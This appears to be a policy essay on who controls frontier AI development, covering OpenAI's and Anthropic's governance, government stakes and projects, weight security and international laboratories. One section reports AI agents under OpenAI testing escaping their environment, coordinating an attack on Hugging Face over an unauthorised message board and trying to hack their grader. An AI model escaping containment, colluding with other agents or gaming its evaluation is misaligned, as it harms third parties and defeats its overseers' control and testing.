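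In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined Google DeepMind is still part of the company. In February 2025 Google dropped its published pledge not to develop AI for weapons. DeepMind's founders were in a strong position before the sale, when Google wanted their team and they could still refuse. Afterwards they needed Google's consent for any new structure, and Google had little reason to give up control of something it had paid for.

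### OpenAI's non-profit and the dismissal of Sam Altman

When OpenAI's founders brought in investors, they kept control by placing the profit-making arm, set up in 2019, under the board of the original non-profit. The directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive, and investors such as Microsoft had no vote on either. OpenAI also capped profits. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the non-profit. In the race models, a smaller prize gives a developer less reason to cut precautions, but a hundredfold return is still very large.

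On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave little further explanation. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

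The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they lost because they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff and its main supplier of computing power. It is less clear whether they would also have lost a dispute over safety. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, and found that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. A board that could point to a dangerous model might have kept more of the staff on its side. But it would have faced the same threat, and staff who were about to get rich from their shares would have had the same reason to doubt the danger.

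### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop it. After discussions with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control, and it completed a revised plan that October. The revised plan removed the profit cap and gave the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%.

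The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general also obtained a condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. On paper, this is stricter than a duty to balance the two. Under the other conditions, a safety committee of the Foundation can stop a model's release, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

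This arrangement has two weaknesses. When it began, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been overruling themselves. The Foundation also held OpenAI shares, then worth about $130 billion. Its directors cannot keep that money for themselves, but they can do more charitable work if the share price rises, and a long delay for safety might lower the price.

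Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to enforce its original mission, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charity. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors. Musk said he would appeal. The attorneys general achieved more because they had authority over the non-profit and used it before the restructuring was complete.

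### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and later gave some control of it to a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company as outside lawyers, describe the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts who would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. Under the design in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have no financial interest in the company. That is an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a quarter of the business it oversees.

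Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, uses its prospectus to describe who now chooses the seven directors:

- The trust elects four of them, through a special share that carries no right to profits.
- Shareholders elect the other three, but a single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of that vote.
- Amazon and Google, which own about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, hold shares with no general vote.
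- The trustees choose their own successors, for renewable terms of one year.

Outside investors therefore cannot elect a single director against the founders' wishes. The founders' share lapses only when, for 90 days, fewer than three of them have remained in the company that holds it (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). After that, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt to take over the board (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*).

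The directors the trust appoints could in principle outvote the founders and replace Amodei as chief executive, but the trust has not always filled its seats. In October 2026 one of its four seats was vacant, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The trustees are also not AI safety specialists. Lichtenberg lists the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be good at noticing when an institution is going wrong, but they would need someone else to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

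It is harder to find out who can change these rules. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined an earlier charter, which allowed shareholders to change the trust's powers with very large majorities of the shares, in one case 85% of the votes. In the version that applied just before the stock market listing, loops found no way to override the trust, and guessed that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that under the new charter the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

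If he is right, Anthropic's leaders and staff have a legal means of doing what their counterparts at OpenAI did in 2023 by threatening to leave. This has some merit, because trustees who choose their own successors could become foolish or corrupt, and somebody should be able to correct them. But it is odd to give that power to the people the trust is supposed to check. Overall, the structure protects much better against impatient shareholders than against founders who change their minds.

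### Anthropic's promises and its bills

Anthropic has already weakened its best-known promise. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The board can amend the policy after consulting the trust. Under the promise that replaced it in February 2026, Time magazine reported, Anthropic would consider a delay if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

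That may well be true, and Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports it. But the promise was valuable because it applied even when stopping would set the company back. OpenAI's 2018 charter makes an even more generous promise, to stop competing with a careful project that is close to building AGI first and help it instead, though OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing.

The stock market has brought Anthropic a great deal of money and large obligations. Its November offering raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Zinner reports that the company has committed to spending about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with about $71 billion due within twelve months. Special shares cannot postpone these bills, because suppliers have contracts,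 and they cannot stop investors without votes from selling. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. These pressures give it a strong reason to think that going faster is safe.

On the other side, Anthropic has sometimes put its principles ahead of its business. Amodei says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and in early 2026 it lost US Defense Department business rather than drop its limits on military use. Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed, with some good decisions that required sacrifice and some bad ones. That seems fair, and such a record is better than one would expect from a company that cared only about profit.

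### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two reports on the attack from August, one by OpenAI and one by outside researchers. The models were running as agents, meaning they could take many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

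Amodei adds that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group and that they tried to hack the system grading them. They did little economic damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet, and that the harm would grow from there. Although he runs a rival company, he doesn't treat the episode as OpenAI's failure alone, since Anthropic and others have had similar, milder incidents.

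This happened even though OpenAI's directors had been under a duty since the previous October to consider only the mission in matters of safety. The company could not contain its own models, and a charter cannot provide that ability. A more cautious company might have tested them later or behind stronger barriers, but Anthropic's incidents suggest that caution offers limited protection.

OpenAI's response was better. It let two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for a total of six days. They wrote a 91-page analysis and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. This is only modest evidence of good motives, because OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about an attack on another company. Six days is not long, but outsiders learned much more than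 they would have from a press release.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model looks like the sort of sacrifice a mission-bound company is supposed to make. It moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei says the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No incident had forced it to wait. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

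The delay probably does little to slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an AI Futures Project estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Anthropic continues its other research during the delay, so it still makes much of the progress it would have made otherwise. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly low, but the effect would have to be many times larger to matter much.

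Another of Anthropic's measures might do more. The company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. So far the company has adopted the rule only as an experiment.

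Some readers of StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would surely expose such a public deception. Amodei also announced the delay on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, which made it easier because the company already had investors' money. I don't conclude from this that the delay was fake.

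The better security and extra staff are worth having even if the schedule hardly changes, and a company that has delayed once may find it easier to delay again.

Lifland's deeper disagreement with Anthropic is about whether to pause. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is far too short to allow this unless the two countries agree to it. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Outsiders cannot test that promise in advance, and Anthropic itself would decide when it applied.

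### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's argument that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

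Such limits need a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes as a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of ten is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute. But they also make models more capable by rewarding them for completing tasks, which need not improve their predictions of ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build something much more dangerous. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

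That is too harsh if other developers agree to the idea and someone enforces it, but OpenAI cannot make that happen alone. Amodei notes that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Lifland agrees with Amodei that the government should be able to block the training and release of models. He expects such decisions to be contentious because the science of risk assessment is still poor, but he prefers them to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

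## The case for a government project

Supporters of a government project would go further than Amodei and Lifland by putting the state in charge of building frontier AI as well as blocking dangerous models.

Supporters' first reason is democratic authority. Superintelligence could decide the outcome of wars and put most people out of work. Nobody elected the executives trying to build it, while voters can at least remove a president. Private companies help make American nuclear weapons but don't own them, and supporters think an equally powerful technology should not be private property either.

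A state also has powers that a company lacks. It can imprison people who leak its secrets, check job applicants against intelligence files, and spy on foreign agencies that are trying to steal from it. Anthropic must keep selling to pay its computing bills, but a government could fund a model through taxes and leave it unreleased for as long as testing took.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence might follow within about a year, as AI took over AI research. He expected the government to step in once officials realised this. He imagined the companies would merge more or less voluntarily under the Defense Department's direction, much as aircraft makers work for it now, and Congress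 would not have to buy them.

Aschenbrenner worried most about theft. He thought the companies guarded their discoveries so badly that Chinese spies could wipe out the American lead. If the United States kept a lead of a year or two, it could spend some of that time on safety, whereas a tie would force it to rush. Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports him, since the leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger, provided all the competitors know each other's capabilities. But the leader in the model uses its lead for safety because it fears a disaster, so a government that thought the danger was small might use the lead to get further ahead.

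In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission wanted to beat China, and a project with that mandate would have a strong reason to hurry.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project, but it gives scientists AI tools and data and does not try to build AGI. Barnett and Scher examined a national project that would race to superintelligence and then control AI development worldwide. They thought it would make safeguards easier to apply and limit how many people had access to dangerous models. But they rated its risk of war as high because it would be an arms race, while they rated the risk under lightly regulated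 private development as moderate. In 2026 the debate turned to who should own the companies and share in their profits.

### Degrees of state control

The mildest form of control is a contract. A department needs only ordinary purchasing law and money from Congress, and it can attach conditions that a company is free to refuse, though refusing can be expensive. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that his department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by banning Anthropic's products and designating the company a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the designation was made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, but an analysis on the legal site Lawfare found that the government had exceeded its authority under that statute.

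The government can impose security requirements on companies that do classified work, but it can classify only information that it owns or controls or that someone produces for it, so it cannot simply declare a private company's research secret. Its main alternative is export control law, which can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used such controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The government never published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), and lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Requiring every frontier developer to protect its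 weights would probably take a new act of Congress.

The government can take a stake in a company only if the company agrees or Congress passes a new law. When it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, much of the $8.9 billion it paid came from grants it had already promised the company, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). Companies would surely challenge a compulsory stake in court as a seizure of property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids.

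Compulsory direction means giving orders to a company that stays in private hands. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept and prioritize defence orders. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might also use the act to reserve so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers disagree about whether this would require Congress's approval. The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic before designating the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein concludes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the legality depends on what the government demands. An order for more of a product that a company already sells is much easier to justify legally than an order to retrain a model without its safeguards.

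Full government ownership would need an act of Congress and fair compensation. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize them without authorisation from Congress. Congress has nationalised a technology before, when it put fissile material under the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946.

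### Protecting the weights

The practical argument for involving the state is strongest on security. A rival that is months behind could catch up at once by stealing the weights of a leading model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of protection by the attackers each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and a few days |
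| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Ten people, $1 million and several months |
| 4 | Leading states' agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, $10 million and a year |
| 5 | The most capable agencies, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, $1 billion and several years |

Ordinary good practice is enough for the first two security levels. To reach the higher levels, a developer has to keep few copies of the model weights, give few people access to them and monitor those people closely. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies.

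In 2024 no developer had reached the third level, according to Belfield. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections close to that level. It said they should stop most criminal groups, but did not claim they would stop states or sophisticated insiders. The company's November 2026 delay, partly to protect its weights better, suggests that its protections still need improvement.

A government project could isolate its model weights more thoroughly than a company that serves customers over the internet. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes disconnecting the project's training centres from outside networks. No one could then shut them down remotely, so the president would have to order a pause through a designated person on site.

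But states lose secrets too. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. North Korean hackers used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across Britain. Governments can also help protect companies without owning them, since private companies already make secret weapons under state security rules. The danger of theft seems a better reason to impose strict security requirements and provide expert help than to nationalise AI companies.

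### Seven features of a safer project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a centralised American AGI project could be made less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. The proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, in which the interviewer prepares questions but lets the conversation range, and on practices in other dangerous industries. They consist of seven safety features:

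1. Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. An employee who disagrees with a decision can take the case to a panel anonymously, through a representative.
2. Any technical employee can halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it. Longer halts need approval from more senior people.
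3. A civilian board of technical experts, with binding powers from Congress, can refuse new training runs and new uses of a model.
4. An audit team checks whether the project follows its safety rules and whether the rules work. A separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitical division follows rivals' progress and plans for crises such as stolen weights or an attempted coup. It stays separate from the builders, who might exaggerate foreign progress to justify going faster.
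6. A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a future AI treaty, for example with devices inside AI chips.
7. A research plan limits how much authority AI systems may have and how far they may speed up the work. If research went thirty times faster, people might need thirty times as many hours to review it.

The second and third features would slow the project down the most. Staff would have to present a safety case before and after pretraining, before using a model internally, and before giving it wider access. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Staff could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

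Nobody has tried this combination on AI, so the evidence for it is expert opinion and analogy. A company could also adopt most of the combination. A government project could add a single set of thresholds for stopping, so that no less careful American company would gain from a pause, though foreign rivals still could.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks researchers cannot yet write full safety cases for systems much more capable than today's. A project that followed its own rules would therefore probably have to stop and wait for scientific breakthroughs. The commission's project seems unlikely to stop once Congress has funded it to race.

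### The 2026 debate over ownership

On 2 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, proposed that the public take a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had already been privately suggesting a government stake to officials. In April, Altman had proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the growth from AI. On the day of Sanders's announcement, Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release.

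Three days later David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Sanders's plan as nationalisation and warned of a "corporate-government fusion". Within hours Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Trump's version was much milder than Sanders's. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes voluntary stakes that would give the government a direct share of the companies' gains.

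Much of the talk of nationalisation that week came from people who feared it. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said he had spent six months warning other executives that "we're going to be nationalized". He thought companies made this more likely when they boasted that AI had let them lay off staff. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, argued that Republicans would sound insincere if they criticised Sanders after saying so little about the government stakes Trump had taken in other companies.

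The bill Sanders introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call, 2026). Large companies would also have to separate their AI business from their other businesses, according to his Senate office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The office estimates that half the companies' shares are worth $7 trillion, which implies about $14 trillion for all of them. Buying the companies outright would therefore cost roughly twice what the federal government spends in a year.

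On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares and had suggested that other AI companies do the same. Reuters could not confirm this, according to its story on BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI had just delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request, and it may have hoped that offering shares would improve relations. Some people on the left defended public stakes more generally. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argued that critics were overlooking the civic benefits.

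In a Time interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies. When asked about taking shares in them instead, he said "I might", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in the company. Meanwhile, the government kept buying stakes in other industries. It held stakes in about 20 companies in June, according to a Cato estimate cited by Lichtenberg, and in 40 by November, according to Klaassen.

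### Control over safety or an interest in speed

A small shareholding would give the government money but almost no control. Outside investors control neither OpenAI's board nor Anthropic's, so an ordinary 5% stake would not let the government elect any directors. Axios points out that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow.

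However, the government already has such a reason. It takes 21% of a company's taxable profits as corporation tax, and a 5% stake would give it a claim to about another 4% of those profits. The stake might still matter more to politicians, because its value rises as soon as the share price does. In the Time interview, Trump said that the government's Intel shares had made it about $60 billion.

Sanders's plan would give the public enough votes to stop a dangerous project, but it would also make the public depend on AI profits. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the commissioners would have to promote public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund would also pay out 5% of its value every year. A $7 trillion fund would pay out $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. OpenAI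 expects to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to Lichtenberg, and companies that lose money rarely pay dividends. If the fund had to raise the whole payout by selling shares, its stake in the companies would shrink from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

A delay that cut the value of the companies by 1% would cost each citizen only about $10 a year, which few would notice. A long halt that halved their value would cost each citizen more than $500 a year, and people would complain to the politicians who oversee the commissioners. The American Action Forum, which also opposes the bill, fears that officials in the boardroom would slow innovation, though people who want more caution may hope for that.

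The government could have control without a share of the profits. A "golden share" gives its holder a veto over certain decisions. The US government has held one in US Steel since 2025 and can, for example, block the company from moving its headquarters. A golden share in an AI developer could give the government a veto over training and releasing models, but no right to profits. A law requiring approval for dangerous models would do much the same without shares, and would apply to every developer.

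### Competence, politics and secrecy

Critics doubt that a government could build frontier AI well. Its pay scales are low, its purchasing is slow, and it has little experience training large models. Supporters reply that it would hire or direct the people who build frontier AI now, as the Manhattan Project did with university physicists and industrial companies. That answers much of the objection, but a secret project would probably lose some of those people. Security clearances normally require American citizenship, and in 2022 about as many leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China as in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Others would refuse to work on weapons. Replacing them would take time, and the project's managers might cut testing to make up the delay.

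A greater worry is that the people in charge would want the wrong things. In the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on the use of AI, while the company insisted on restraint. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that letting officials "extort American companies" was not why Congress passed the Defense Production Act. A government could reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful military operations it will support, but in a government project under the same officials, there would have been no company to refuse their demands.

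The usual reply is to put a board of experts between politicians and the technology. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the board roughly like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. But in June 2025, Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended. A board would offer little protection if the president could dismiss members who refused him something he badly wanted. Congress could forbid such dismissals, but only if the courts allowed it. An expert board would also do little to stop a leader from using the project's AI to seize power, a danger that Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves aside.

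Secrecy protects a model's weights, but it also hides mistakes. A classified project could have kept secret both the attack on Hugging Face and the outside investigation of it. It would also have more trouble convincing a rival country that it had slowed down, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this kind of secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain.

Supporters answer that secret programmes already have overseers, including congressional committees and inspectors general, who can demand documents and hear complaints from staff. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adding a specialist inspector and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. Independent assessors with security clearances could help settle these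 disputes, but they would need the government's permission to publish their findings.

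## The case for public laboratories and joint international projects

A government project would remove the profit motive but leave one country in control of the result. Bengio wants to make sure that no single company or government can abuse AGI. People who share this aim have proposed public laboratories and joint international projects.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments. Their only job would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person set those goals. Bengio expected some criminals and careless developers to slip past any regulation, so people would need defensive AI more capable than the AI attacking them.

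An umbrella organisation would set the laboratories' safety standards and might pool their computing power. The laboratories would share discoveries with one another but keep many of them from everyone else, since an attacker could study a published defence and design an attack that avoids it. In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio compared these laboratories to academic ones that do classified research.

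Bengio rejected companies for this job because investors would push for sales. For example, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses. He distrusted governments too, because they might want the technology for military dominance or for use against political opponents at home. He proposed that several democracies negotiate the funding together and forbid both uses. That would make it harder for one government to use the laboratories for its own purposes, though any of them could still threaten to withdraw its funding.

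Bengio wanted several laboratories so that no single failure would be fatal. If one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others would have equally capable systems. But each laboratory also adds risk. If five laboratories each had an independent 2% chance of creating a rogue AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10%. The extra laboratories make the world safer only if good AIs can defeat a bad one. Bengio doubted this in his later essay on objections to AI safety, where he was answering people who want everyone to have their own AGI. He pointed out that a rogue AI could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it before anyone had a cure. A few careful laboratories would be less likely to create a rogue AI than a world where everyone had AGI, but they would have the same trouble stopping one.

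### A public option

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders worry about more ordinary abuses. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023), they compare a future AI assistant to a butler who hears everything and secretly works for a technology company. They want the US government to fund and direct its own AI programme, whose models any small business or charity could build on. The programme would not need to own chip factories or data centres. At the time, a training run cost more than $100 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a state.

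They considered having the government buy models from companies instead, but the public would have little insight into how the companies trained them. They also thought non-profits were no substitute, because donors and leaders change their minds, as OpenAI's did. They conceded that a public developer might be slower and build worse models, but thought wider access would be worth it.

That is a reasonable answer if the aim is privacy or access. It does less to reduce catastrophic risk, because the private developers would carry on as before. A public developer that kept up with them would be one more competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model more competitors usually mean more danger. One that stayed well behind would hardly affect the race, but it could still be useful because its staff would learn how to train large models, and regulators need people with that knowledge.

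### LawZero and Apertus

Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory. It grew out of Mila, his research institute in Montreal, and was incorporated in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor AI agents and keep them within safe limits. LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had promised up to C$300 million for this work in September 2026. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

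LawZero, a non-profit funded by two governments, is a small version of what Bengio proposed in 2023. It says it chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressures. But Canada's AI minister praised the grant for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and helping to build AI "on Canadian terms", which sounds like the national interest that Bengio wanted to keep out.

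The grant is worth about US$215 million, which would cover roughly a year of Z.ai's spending on research computing, or about two days of Anthropic's on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. LawZero therefore cannot build the defensive AI of Bengio's original plan, which had to be more capable than its opponents. It may not need to if a cheaper system can reliably monitor a more capable one, but researchers don't yet know how far that is possible.

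Apertus, the Swiss public model, is also far from the frontier. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier. Apertus's makers trained it on about 4,000 chips, while Belfield estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre would hold about a million similar chips.

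### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield thinks that only the largest companies, national governments and groups of governments will be able to afford the frontier. He ranks these from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven properties:

| Property | Companies | One nation | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: outsiders cannot steal the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
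| Safe: it releases nothing until tests show it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it does not feed a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it does not make conflict more likely | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by those who control it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and he says experts have not reached a consensus. The allied project comes first on five properties and last on feasibility. Rankings don't show how large the differences are, so a project could be only slightly better on five properties and still have almost no chance of happening.

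His candidates for membership include Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with the main chipmakers and AI developers. He would build the partnership in five phases:

1. The governments agree on money, partners and a site. They commit to buying the next generation of AI chips in advance, because other customers will already have ordered the current one.
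2. A pilot project trains one frontier model, with tests before, during and after training and enough security to resist foreign spies. Members use the model through a central online service, or license organisations at home to hold copies of the weights.
3. If the pilot goes well, the members pay for a larger cluster of chips and a new model. They face the same decision again every year or two, so nobody has to commit the whole sum at the start.
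4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project. Companies can join it, build smaller models or adapt the project's own.
5. The project shares evidence about its training runs with rivals such as China, and might admit inspectors, as countries do under arms control treaties.

Companies would profit from the partnership, so it would not remove the profit motive. Belfield thinks companies would fight nationalisation in court and would do better work as willing partners than as reluctant ones.

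It also would not fully remove American control. He expects the US government to make the final decisions after informing or consulting its allies, who could object or leave. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft and allied countries receive work and technology according to what they pay. The programme cost about $400 billion, excluding running costs, and he acknowledges that it became notorious for delays and overspending. It also gave junior partners little power. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, a member since 2002, for buying Russian air defences.

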